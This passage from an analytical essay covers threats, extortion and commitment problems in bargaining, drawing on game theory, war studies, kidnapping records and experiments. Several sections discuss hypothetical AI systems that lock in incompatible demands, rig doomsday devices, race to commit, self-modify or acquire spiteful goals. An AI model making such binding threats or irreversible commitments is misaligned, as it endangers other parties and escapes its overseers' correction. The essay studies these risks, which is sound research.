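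### Who is exposed

The harm ratio depends on both the target's values and the threatener's means. It is high if the target regards something as terrible and the threatener can produce it with few resources. Suppose a third group, C, also holds 50 units, but A can do at most 3 units of harm to C, by C's values, for each unit A spends. By pledging 5 units, A could extract 27.5 units from B but only 5 from C.

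A threatener who can choose will look for the most vulnerable target. Sharing values with powerful groups can offer some protection, because they may retaliate against a threat that hurts them too, and the threatener may also dislike the harm. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes this as a weak argument for spreading one's values, but notes that more widespread values may become a more likely target.

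Groups that won't threaten in return are also vulnerable to extortion. If B could match A's threat but refuses on principle, it ends up with 22.5 units instead of the 50 it could have kept. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people who hold the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources through extortion even if nobody ever executes a threat. In the example, A could cause such a loss by pledging 9 units, without spending any of them.

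The risk that people who hold the correct moral view will be exploited depends on what that view is. If it judges acts only by their results, it might permit threats that are likely to work, which would make its holders harder to exploit. But they would have to be prepared to create things that other groups hate, and the threats would protect them only as long as negotiations never failed.

Concessions alone also do limited damage. If A spends what it extracts on things B is indifferent to, B's score can fall to 0 but no lower, because B can't hand over more than it has. The future would be worse than nothing by B's values only if A carried out its threat or used the extracted resources in a way B considers bad.

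### What the model takes for granted

Nash's model has only two sides, and a threat that hurts many parties at once can extract more. Kohlberg and Neyman extend his solution to more parties and consider a regulator who can block a project. If there is only one other person and both would lose the same amount from blocking, the power to block is worth nothing extra. If very many people depend on the approval, the regulator's position is worth about 25 per cent of the total output. When two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth about 42 per cent, but this falls to 8.5 per cent if either one's approval is enough. An expected punishment equal to half the lost output for blocking the project without good reason would cut the single regulator's share from 25 to about 6 per cent.

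The simple formula also assumes that a unit taken from B is worth a unit to A. Baumann suggests that potential targets could hold their wealth in forms that are useless to a threatener, as knowledge often is. Suppose B's units are worth only half as much to A as to B. Maximising the product of the two sides' gains gives a concession of 25 units, from which A gains 12.5. This cuts A's gain by more than half but hardly changes B's loss. If the units were worth only a quarter as much to A, B would concede 20 units and A would gain 5. That is no more than A risks, so the threat would fail Baumann's first test. In this model, B is completely safe only if its units are worth no more than a twelfth as much to A.

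Nash also assumed that the parties would carry out their threats and keep their agreements. If A is free to back down, and B knows A would, the disagreement outcome is again 50 each and A extracts nothing. If both sides think there is a one-half chance that A would carry out the threat, the expected difference between them after failed talks is 27.5, and A extracts 13.75 units. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts than in Nash's one-off setting.

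The agreement has to bind A too. If A could repeat the threat after B gave in, it could take the 22.5 units B had left. B would then have little reason to give in the first time, so a threatener who wants a large concession needs a believable promise to stop as well as a believable threat.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) assumes that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. If B is the better bargainer, it may give up less than 27.5 units. If B can hide what it most dislikes, A may have to settle for a weaker threat. At a harm ratio of 4, the same 5 pledged units would bring A only 7.5. But A may then also misjudge how much B will give up, and the talks may fail.

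## Why threats get carried out although both sides lose

Once A has bound itself, carrying out the threat would leave A with 45 and B with −10, and both groups would prefer almost any deal to that. So two well-informed groups should always reach a deal, and A should never have to carry out its threat.

Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states bargaining over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell compares this with an older paradox about strikes, which also cost both sides something they could have shared.

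Fearon complained that most explanations of war show only why fighting might look attractive, not why the two sides miss a settlement that both would prefer. He thought rational leaders could miss one mainly because they have private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, or because they can't commit to keeping the settlement. He also considered disputes over indivisible things, but found this explanation less convincing.

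### Hidden information and bluffing

Suppose A doesn't know how much B minds the harm. A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B would count it as a loss of 60 and a 30 per cent chance that B would count it as a loss of 10. A has to bind itself to one demand before it finds out which.

If A demands 9 units, B will concede in either case, so A gains 9 for certain. If A demands 27.5, B will concede only if it minds a lot, and A's expected gain is 0.7 × 27.5 − 0.3 × 5 = 17.75. A therefore makes the larger demand, and three times in ten it has to carry out the threat. In those cases A gets 45 and B gets 40, although the smaller demand would have left them with 59 and 41. Fearon's model of war gives a similar result. One state seizes some territory and the other decides whether to fight. If the first state is unsure how costly the other would find a war, and its own costs aren't too large,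 it does best to seize enough to create some risk of war.

If B hardly minds the harm, it would like to tell A so. But B would say the same if it minded a great deal, because the smaller demand would save it 18.5 units. A therefore learns nothing from the statement and ignores it.

Fearon finds this pattern in the crisis of July 1914. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, since Germany's leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have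 seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down. The case is a useful illustration of the mechanism but weaker as proof, because historians still disagree about whether Germany wanted a larger war.

Actions can be more convincing than words, but only if whoever takes them has to give something up. To show that it hardly minds, B might let A do a little of the harm without protest. But B might also do this if it minded a lot and gained enough from the pretence. Eaton and Engers (1994), in *Threats and Promises*, call this dissembling, and note that it can make an attempt to discourage a behaviour encourage it instead. Signals that require giving something up can also be dangerous in themselves. In Fearon's account, a state may deliberately run a real risk of war to show that it would fight, because a less determined state would not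 dare to.

Threateners also bluff. If B assigns probability b to A having really bound itself, B's expected score is 50 − 60b if it refuses and 22.5 if it concedes 27.5 units. B therefore does better to refuse if b is below about 46 per cent. If enough threats of this kind are bluffs, B will refuse them all, including those from threateners who can no longer back down. Those threateners would not have bound themselves if they had known about B's doubts, but they may not have known.

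Hidden information about strength causes a further problem, beyond those caused by hidden preferences and commitments. In *Causes of War*, a survey of formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain that if both sides know who would probably win a war, they can divide what they are fighting over in proportion to their strength. Each side will prefer its share to war, regardless of how much it minds fighting, so a mediator who proposes this division can guarantee peace. If strength itself is hidden, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will accept only a large share, and a weak side would claim to be strong unless the claim carried some risk of war.

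Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the two armies, but states seldom reveal such knowledge, because an enemy could use it. A threatener may have a similar difficulty. If A shows B exactly how it would do the harm, B may find a way to prevent it, but if A shows nothing, B may doubt that A can do it.

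### Indivisible goods and deals that would not last

Fearon doubted that much conflict happens because the thing in dispute can't be divided, as with a throne or a holy site that two religions each claim in full. The loser can usually take money, land or a concession on some other issue instead. The parties could also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. In the quarrel over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, the two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but that would have broken so many conventions that it was politically unworkable. Fearon concluded that the real obstacle to compromise usually lies in domestic politics or something similar.

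His argument applies well to groups dividing up galaxies, which they can share out in almost any proportion. If two groups both wanted the whole Earth, one could still take it and compensate the other with other places, but only if each would accept something else in exchange for what it wants. Baliga and Sjöström mention scholars who hold that pride, ideology or the sacredness of a place can rule out any compromise. They also mention the objection that the loser of a draw by lot may still fight unless something binds him to accept the result.

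Deals that don't involve lotteries can also be hard to enforce. B may refuse a demand it would otherwise accept if it expects A to come back for more. Suppose the harm would cause B a loss of 40 instead of 60, and A can inflict it only once. Refusing leaves B with 10, so B would pay 20 units and keep 30 if it expected A to stop there. But if B expects A to repeat the threat until B has nothing left, paying leads to 0 and refusing is better. A then carries out the threat and ends up with 45, although it would have had 70 if it could have made B believe it would stop.

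Paying can also make the threatener stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. In their version, giving resources to rebels makes them more dangerous, so a government may prefer to fight at once. They note that a series of short-term deals can sometimes avoid war, if power grows smoothly with wealth and the rebels can commit themselves for at least a short time.

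Better contracts would solve these problems of enforcement. They would not solve the next one, in which both sides commit themselves too well.

### Commitments made before either side can see the other's

Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter. A letter binds its writer when he signs it, but the other person can't know about it until it arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they have bound themselves to different prices and there is no sale.

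Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) turned this idea into a formal model. In its simplest version, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it, each side decides whether to try to commit itself to a demand, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability q. In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found that if trying has a small cost, both sides will try, and each will demand the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept. Both attempts succeed with probability q², and the result is a conflict that neither side wanted.

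Fearon's $100 example can show why both sides try. Suppose the two states start with $50 each, and war would again leave each with an expected $30. A state that succeeds alone can demand $70, because the other would rather keep $30 than fight. If each attempt has an even chance of success, a state can expect the following, before subtracting the cost of trying.

| | The other state tries | The other state doesn't try |
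|---|---|---|
| This state tries | $45 | $60 |
| This state doesn't try | $40 | $50 |

The $45 is the average of four equally likely results: only this state succeeds and it gets $70, only the other succeeds and this state gets $30, both succeed and fight for an expected $30, or neither succeeds and this state keeps $50. If trying costs less than $5, each state does better by trying, whatever the other does. So both try, and they go to war a quarter of the time, although both would do better on average if neither tried.

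Making commitments more reliable increases the danger. If each attempt succeeds nine times in ten, both states still try as long as trying costs less than $1.80, and they now go to war 81 per cent of the time. The pressure on both to try disappears only when success is certain, because a state that is sure the other will commit itself then gains nothing by doing the same. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the result likewise requires that attempts at commitment may fail and that the sides can make them only before they negotiate.

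In this model, a costlier war makes trying more attractive. If war cost each state $30 instead of $20, a state that succeeded alone could demand $80, and the gain from trying when the other also tries would rise from $5 to $7.50. Baliga and Sjöström find that when only each side knows its own cost of trying, a higher cost of war can therefore make war more likely. The same reasoning suggests that a more terrible threat is not necessarily safer, since it also supports larger demands.

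These results depend on how firmly a commitment holds. Crawford also studied negotiators who can back down if they accept a penalty whose size only they know. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed that disagreement can then occur, and that some chance of it is unavoidable when the penalty is unlikely to be very large. A negotiator who expects the other to back down has more reason to be bold. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) considers commitments that wear off at random. The negotiators begin with incompatible demands and agree when one commitment wears off, so the loss comes from delay. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, outcomes approach a version of Nash's bargaining solution as both sides' power to commit goes to zero. Weak or temporary commitments are therefore much less worrying than an unbreakable contract.

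Baliga and Sjöström describe a case from the 1750s, when France and Britain both claimed the Ohio River Valley. Each sent expeditions and built forts to support its claim, and according to the historian they cite, neither government wanted a war. But their forces clashed after local commanders acted in ways nobody had foreseen, and neither side found it possible to back down.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version with two AI systems. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, but the other needs time to verify this. Both may lock in the demand during that delay, and their claims then total 120 per cent. In another of the Center's examples, two AI systems negotiating over a successor's values submit their instructions at the same moment. One demands half no matter what, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if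 it doesn't get it.

The Center says that making the commitments revocable would not necessarily solve the problem. Each AI could demand 60 per cent unless it verifies that the other has already locked in an incompatible demand. If the second AI knows that the first would then settle for 40, it has an incentive to lock in 60. The first may foresee this and decide that an unconditional demand is safer, and the second may reason likewise. An escape clause would not invite exploitation in this way if the other side gained nothing by being stubborn.

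### Commitment races

The target of a threat can commit itself too. Suppose A can bind itself to carry out its threat and B can bind itself never to concede. If B sees A's commitment first, B concedes 27.5 units. If A sees B's commitment first, A has no reason to threaten, and both keep 50. If each binds itself before seeing the other's commitment, A carries out the threat, and A ends up with 45 and B with −10.

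Each side therefore wants the other to learn of its commitment before the other has made one. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can lead to a race. It discusses agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents will threaten others when they expect to gain from it, and will give in to believable threats unless they have a reputation to protect. The agent that commits first can then largely control what the other does.

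"First" here refers to what each agent knows about the other, and only loosely to clock time. An agent that learns of a threat before making its own commitment will concede, so the knowledge makes it easier to exploit. In the example, B would have done better to bind itself before looking at what A had done, provided A knew this in time. An agent in a commitment race may avoid information that would ordinarily help it, because others can predict how it would react.

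This creates pressure to commit before thinking things through. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand beyond Nash's bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Years later they meet and end up locked in a war, though neither set out to threaten anyone. Two groups that disagree about the default could get into similar trouble, since one may see a demand as the settlement of an old claim and the other may see it as extortion.

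One objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that intelligent agents would see the disaster coming and choose better commitments. He replies that the pressure to commit early may make them act before they are wise enough to see it, although they also have a reason to wait and learn more. A second objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that AI systems could make devastating commitments just by changing their code, that others would find these commitments easier to believe, and that some AI systems might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. A third objection is that an agent foolish enough to rush into this would be too foolish to be dangerous. He hopes this is true but would not count on it. He describes his claims as strong, vague and weakly held, and isn't certain that the problem is big.

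Whether an agent should bind itself early depends largely on whether it gains more by doing so than by waiting to learn what the other side has done. The two groups in the example differ sharply on this. Suppose A will threaten B unless it learns in time that B has bound itself to refuse. If B's commitment comes in time, B keeps 50 instead of 22.5, a gain of 27.5. If it comes too late, B gets −10 instead of 22.5, a loss of 32.5. So B should bind itself without looking only if it thinks the chance of being in time is above about 54 per cent. A gains 27.5 if B turns out to be free to concede and loses only 5 if B has already bound itself, so A should bind itself without looking even at a much lower chance of success.

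### How much refusal a threatener can tolerate

The odds that A can accept follow from a short calculation. Let G be what the threatener gains from a concession, c what it loses by carrying out the threat, and r the chance that the target refuses. The threatener's expected gain is

(1 − r)G − rc

which is positive when

r < G / (G + c)

With G = 27.5 and c = 5, the threshold is 27.5 / 32.5, or about 85 per cent. A can therefore expect to gain from a threat that fails four times out of five. The smaller demand of 20 units gives a threshold of 80 per cent, the same as in Gauthier's early defence of deterrence.

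If the concession is the one in Nash's model, G equals c(k − 1)/2, where k is the harm ratio. The threshold then simplifies to

(k − 1) / (k + 1)

A threatener can tolerate refusal a third of the time at a harm ratio of 2, and about 85 per cent of the time at a ratio of 12, as long as the target owns enough to pay. So the more harm a threat does for each unit spent, the more often the threatener can tolerate its failure.

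A threat that is barely worth making can still do great harm overall. Suppose there are 100 pairs of groups like A and B, in which every threatener binds itself to a demand of 27.5 and 80 of the targets refuse. The threateners gain 20 × 27.5 = 550 units from concessions and lose 80 × 5 = 400 by carrying out threats, for a net gain of 150. The targets lose 550 units in concessions and 80 × 60 = 4,800 from the threats carried out against them. On average, each threatener gains 1.5 units and each target loses 53.5.

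The calculation assumes that the threats are binding and that A can't tell which targets would refuse. If A could tell, it would threaten only the targets that would give in, and it would never have to carry out a threat. If the threats weren't binding, every target that knew this would refuse. Threats are dangerous when A can make its own commitment visible but can't see how a particular target will respond.

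The calculation also leaves out retaliation and future dealings. If B made an equal counterthreat, A would risk 65 units, and the threshold for a demand of 20 would fall from 80 per cent to about 24 per cent. A threatener that often fails may also encourage others to refuse. How often targets will refuse is an empirical question that the threshold doesn't answer. The calculation does show that expecting frequent refusal is not in itself a reason to stop making threats.

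### Would agents that can inspect each other avoid this?

Most of these failures begin with something one side can't see, so very capable agents might avoid them by letting each other see it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's, could do this. The essay is part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni.

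AGIs could make copies of themselves and let others examine the copies until they were satisfied. They could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty, which would solve many enforcement problems. If an agent worried that inspection might reveal a weakness as well as its willingness to fight, copies of both agents could inspect each other and report only what the agents need to reach a deal.

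Sometimes hidden information comes out simply because it can be proved. In the earlier example, a B that counts the harm as a loss of only 10 would choose to prove it, because A would then demand 9 instead of 27.5. A could infer that any B that offers no proof minds the harm a great deal. A would demand 27.5 from that B and get it, so no threat would need to be carried out. Inspection prevents the harm here, but it also removes the uncertainty that might have protected some targets from a large demand.

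Clifton gives three reasons why capable agents might still fail to disclose enough:

- Building successors that others can inspect may take time, and an agent that stops to do it may fall behind its rivals.
- Early AI systems may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can design such successors or examine each other properly.
- Even in the far future, some civilisations may be so complex that others could learn how they would behave only by running expensive simulations of them.

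The first two reasons apply mainly during a period of transition, but a binding commitment made then could outlast it. The third would persist, though a group that wanted others to understand it might hand its negotiations to a simpler successor.

Incompatible commitments are a more serious problem for the hopeful view. Clifton argues that neither perfect disclosure nor perfect credibility would remove them, because agents will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others will commit to. When B inspects A, B learns what A has already done. If B has already committed to refusing, neither can change the result, however closely they examine the two commitments. To avoid this, they would have to inspect each other before committing, and the commitment race gives each a reason not to wait.

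Conditional commitments could help. Clifton suggests that agents could adopt a hierarchy of them, so that if their first commitments clash, they try a second round of bargaining, and if that fails, a third. But an agent that expects a generous second round has less reason to make modest demands in the first. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the same worry about revocable demands. The later rounds would have to limit the damage without rewarding the side that asked for too much.

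Small improvements could even make things worse. Clifton notes that more credible commitments might embolden agents to commit themselves to threats more often, which might raise the total losses from conflict. In the $100 model, for example, war became more frequent when attempts to commit succeeded more often. Complete transparency before anyone commits would probably prevent most executed threats between rational agents, but it is much less clear that each step towards it would help, especially if agents learn to bind themselves before they learn to inspect one another.

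The argument for a deal also assumes that both sides dislike the harm or its cost. Clifton describes agents that are spiteful, and agents so unforgiving that they would rather punish someone forever than accept a settlement they didn't choose. He thinks the extreme forms are unlikely, but even milder forms would shrink the range of deals that both sides prefer to conflict. Training that rewards AI systems for beating each other rather than for doing well might produce such preferences, and so might self-modification. If A has made itself want strongly enough to carry out its threat, B may have nothing to offer that A would prefer.

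## What records and experiments show about threats being carried out

Threats are less worth making when targets often refuse, and the harm they do depends on how often threateners then carry them out. Nobody has data on groups that bargain over the long-term future. The nearest evidence comes from governments, kidnappers and paid volunteers in experiments, who can seldom bind themselves completely.

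### Threats between states

Schelling called a threat "compellent" if it demands a change, and "deterrent" if it aims to stop the target from doing something. Alice's threat is compellent, because she wants Bob to hand over resources. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another change something material, and threatened military force if it didn't. It leaves out threats between states already at war and those against rebels or terrorists. The episodes averaged 2.5 a year and were most frequent in 1935–39, when Germany and Japan were expanding.

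The target complied fully in 87 episodes, or 41.4 per cent. Sechser counts the other 123 as failures, including those where the target met only some of the demands. Group A in the numerical example could tolerate a 59 per cent failure rate because it risked only 5 units, but a state that threatens war may have far more to lose.

Some failed threats are carried out and others are dropped. In 1990 Iraq rejected a demand to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies drove its forces out. In 1979 Iran's revolutionary government rejected a demand to free the hostages from the American embassy, and the United States had in effect dropped its threat by the time Iran released them in 1981. Sechser's dataset records whether the threatening state used force, but his article doesn't give the number of refused threats that led to force. That number would be hard to interpret anyway, since a state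 may use a little force to show its resolve before the target complies.

States also differ from Alice because they can gain by carrying out a threat, while she would gain nothing. Many challengers in the dataset took by force what the target had refused to give, and more than half of the episodes involved territory. Some challengers may have wanted a refusal, as Austria did when it sent Serbia its ultimatum in 1914. Sechser includes threats that look insincere in hindsight, because the targets couldn't be sure at the time that they were insincere.

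Nuclear threats are closer to Alice's, since nuclear weapons are much better suited to causing harm than to seizing things. They don't seem to have won many concessions. When a state with nuclear weapons threatened one without them, it succeeded in 6 of 33 episodes, or 18 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in all other episodes. Of those six successes, only the Soviet threat against France in 1956 plausibly involved the possible use of nuclear weapons. *Standoffs*, a later book chapter that uses the same dataset, likewise concludes that nuclear states make no more effective compellent threats than other states. It reasons that carrying out a nuclear threat could bring repercussions such as sanctions and isolation, and that the coercer's own survival is rarely at stake. Leaders could deliberately run a risk of nuclear war instead, but they usually prefer to stay in control.

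Sechser's figures give some support to the idea that threateners need to do more than talk. Half of the threats that came with a mobilisation or another show of force succeeded, compared with one in eight of the rest. But there is no sign that public promises help. Some theorists expect democratic leaders to make more believable threats because voters would punish them for backing down, much as Schelling's house buyer would lose his bet, yet democracies succeeded 40 per cent of the time and other states 42 per cent. Challengers also rarely set an explicit deadline, since leaders like to keep their options open. Few of these threats look like the binding commitments that the theory describes.

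Military strength didn't help much either. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded in 36 per cent of episodes, compared with 60 per cent for those that spent less. Sechser has argued that giving in to a powerful state is more dangerous for a target's reputation, so the target has more reason to stand firm. This resembles B's fear that A will come back for more. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) reviews cases in which threats or force seem to have strengthened the target's resolve, offers an explanation based on reputation and honour, and considers whether something else could have produced the same pattern.

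These are all simple comparisons, and states choose when to make threats. A strong state may get easy concessions without threatening anyone, which would leave only its harder demands in the dataset. Sechser describes a similar argument by Fearon about deterrence. If a defender obviously cares about an ally, only an unusually determined attacker will provoke a crisis over that ally, so the crises that do occur may often end badly for the defender.

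Deterrent threats are even harder to count. Fearon (2002) recalls a dispute over a study in which Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found that such threats had succeeded in 34 of 58 cases. Lebow and Stein (1990) objected to the way two prominent studies identified successes, because researchers can't easily know what a would-be attacker intended. If it never meant to attack, the threat achieved nothing. Some of the most important deterrent threats also work without being stated, so there is no episode to count. Sechser thinks this matters less for compellent threats, since it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action. But a weak state might give way before its neighbour demands anything, and his dataset would then miss the concession.

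### Kidnapping and the refusal to pay

Some governments refuse on principle to make concessions to terrorists who take hostages. If refusal deters later threats, the effect should show up in the record of kidnappings.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied three groups of countries that differ in how often they concede. They used a statistical model that lets the rate of kidnappings shift at certain points. Depending on the group of countries, terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013. Such records can't easily rule out other causes, since a terrorist group growing stronger may both win more concessions and take more hostages.

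*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the research organisation RAND Corporation, found little evidence that refusing concessions deters kidnappers. The US and British governments have the clearest policies of refusal, and the database Jenkins used lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016 and 149 cases involving British citizens. France and Germany, which are presumed to have paid ransoms regularly, had 143 and 108 cases.

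These totals don't contradict Brandt and his colleagues. There may be more Americans and Britons in dangerous places, and kidnappers might have taken still more of them if their governments had paid. Jenkins also thinks that concessions probably encourage kidnapping, though he admits this view is not well supported. But he doubts that one government's refusal does much to protect its own citizens. In conflict zones, kidnappers often take whoever is at hand, and criminal gangs sell hostages on to terrorists. One country's refusal therefore makes kidnapping only slightly less profitable, and payments by others may keep it going.

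Kidnappers may not believe the refusal either. American policy took shape in March 1973, when terrorists in Sudan seized two American diplomats and President Nixon told a press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and killed the diplomats hours later. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help freeing hostages in Lebanon. Some hostages came home, but the kidnappers took others. The United States has also let other governments make concessions to free Americans, and has not stopped families and companies from paying. Kidnappers who know this have good reason to expect some reward.

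Refusal can also push kidnappers towards other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, urban guerrillas began kidnapping business executives. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Early RAND research compared Argentina with Brazil, whose government made concessions, and Uruguay, whose government did not. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes the decline mostly to the destruction of the groups responsible, though he does not endorse the brutal methods those governments used.

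Refusal seems to affect what happens to the hostages more. Jenkins cites a 2015 study published by the US military academy at West Point, which found that jihadist groups were nearly four times as likely to murder American hostages as other Western ones. He warns that the groups' hostility to the United States may explain part of the difference. Killing a hostage can also bring a group publicity and recruits, and some kidnappers make demands they expect the government to reject so that they can blame it for the death. Kidnappers with these motives don't need a binding commitment to carry out a threat, and a policy of refusal gives them no reason to stop.

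### Threats in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether people carry out a threat after it is refused. *Credible Threats*, a draft paper by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), reports on 294 participants at Virginia Tech who played 20 rounds of a game, with a partner assigned at random each round. In one version, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab $17 and leave him $3. If she grabs, he can accept or punish her, and punishing leaves both with nothing. In half of the sessions, the second player could send her a short message before she chose.

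The message binds nobody, so by backward induction a threat should make no difference if the second player cares only about money. Dufwenberg and his co-authors suggest that anger can make it believable. In their model, the second player's frustration is the gap between what he expected and the most he can still get. If he expected her to share and she grabs, the gap is 13 − 3 = 10. The model then lowers his satisfaction by his frustration times her payoff times θ, a number for how easily he gets angry:

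Value of accepting = 3 − θ × 10 × 17

Value of punishing = 0

He will punish if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had expected her to grab, he would feel no frustration and would accept. A threat can therefore become credible if he thinks she believes it, because he then expects her to share and will be angry if she doesn't. This is an accidental form of self-modification that requires no contract or drug.

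The second players used messages to make threats more than half the time. In a second, longer game, the first player had to grab twice, and the second player sent the message after her first grab. Threats had similar results in both games.

| | Simple game | Longer game |
|---|---|---|
| Threats made | 401 | 308 |
| First player conceded | 264 (66%) | 169 (55%) |
| First player refused, second player dropped the threat | 78 (19%) | 79 (26%) |
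| First player refused, second player executed the threat | 59 (15%) | 60 (19%) |

In both games, second players carried out 43 per cent of the threats that first players had refused. Second players who had sent some other message punished 18 per cent of grabs in the simple game and 23 per cent in the longer one. Some of this gap probably comes from who chose to make threats, since second players who said they were more willing to punish unfair offers also sent more threats.

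In the simple game, first players estimated on average a 41 per cent chance of being punished for a grab in sessions without messages, and a 60 per cent chance after reading a message. Second players' estimates of how likely they were to punish rose less, from 38 to 45 per cent. First players therefore expected more punishment than second players planned, so some threats may have succeeded as bluffs.

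Comparing whole sessions avoids the problem that players choose for themselves whether to threaten. Across both games, first players shared 58 per cent of the time in sessions with messages and 41 per cent in those without. Second players punished about 30 per cent of grabs in both kinds of session. Because there were fewer grabs to punish, punishment ended about 13 per cent of games with messages and 18 per cent of those without. Each punishment destroyed $20, so a pair earned $1.05 more on average when messages were possible. Second players gained more than this amount, and first players ended up with less than they did without messages.

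Many second players punished grabs even when they couldn't send a message, so a threat could warn the first player of a punishment that might have happened anyway. Alice, by contrast, would have left the animals alone if she hadn't made her threat. The experiment therefore doesn't show that letting people make threats generally reduces harm.

The experiment also varied how much each player would lose from punishment. The table shows the results for the simple game, with the harm ratio calculated from the payoffs.

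| Second player gives up | First player loses | Harm ratio | First player shares, without / with messages | Second player punishes a grab, without / with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $19 | 19 | 68% / 85% | 65% / 50% |
| $2 | $18 | 9 | 65% / 75% | 48% / 50% |
| $3 | $17 | 5.7 | 35% / 63% | 38% / 31% |
| $4 | $16 | 4 | 14% / 35% | 23% / 24% |
| $5 | $15 | 3 | 8% / 25% | 8% / 20% |

First players gave way more often when the harm ratio was high, as one would expect from the theory of threats. But the fairness of the second player's demand changed along with the ratio. In the top row, sharing gave the first player $9 and the second $11, while grabbing gave them $19 and $1, so the second player was defending a nearly equal split. In the bottom row, sharing gave them $5 and $15 and grabbing gave them $15 and $5, so his demand was as lopsided as the outcome he was trying to prevent. We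 can't tell from the experiment how much of the pattern comes from the harm ratio and how much from fairness. If an extortionist's demand is obviously unfair, fewer people might give way, and he might be less angry when they refuse.

Earlier experiments also suggest that people carry out only some of their threats. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), an earlier draft of the same paper, describes an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson in which one person invests first and the other may then try to take most of the return (the hold-up problem). Participants mostly kept their promises but tended not to carry out their threats. However, they made only nine threats, and carried out one of the five they could act on. In experiments by Rachel Croson and colleagues, people who threatened to reject low offers received higher ones, and were more likely to reject the low offers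 they did get. David Masclet and colleagues found that threats raised contributions to a shared fund, but less as the game went on.

In the Virginia Tech experiment, second players backed down after 57 per cent of refusals and carried out 119 of 276 refused threats. If unbreakable contracts had bound second players to their threats, they would have carried out all 276, assuming first players refused just as often. First players who knew about the contracts would presumably have refused less often, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

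## How much value executed threats destroy on different moral views

Nobody knows how often groups dividing up the long-term future would carry out their threats, but we can work out the damage for any given amount of execution. Let e be the share of all resources that goes to executed threats. Let w be the harm that a unit of those resources does, on a given moral view, compared with the good that a unit does in its best use. If everything else goes to its best use, the value of the future relative to the best case is roughly

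(1 − e) − w × e

The future's value falls to zero when e = 1 / (1 + w), the break-even share. Above that share, the future is worse than nothing on the view in question.

In a footnote to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two cases in which executed threats take 1 per cent of all resources. If goods and bads weigh equally, as they do for classical utilitarians, even the worst threats reduce the value of the future by only 2 percentage points, one for the good those resources no longer do and one for the harm they do instead. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the total value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty future, even though 99 per cent of resources are doing as much good as possible.

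Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by the same two philosophers, sets out a scale for such judgements. Extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. "Best feasible" means about as good as the top one in 10,000 possible outcomes. A future is "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. By the formula, an otherwise perfect future drops below that mark at half the break-even share.

| Weight of bads (w) | No longer mostly great above | Worse than nothing above |
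|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 12 | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

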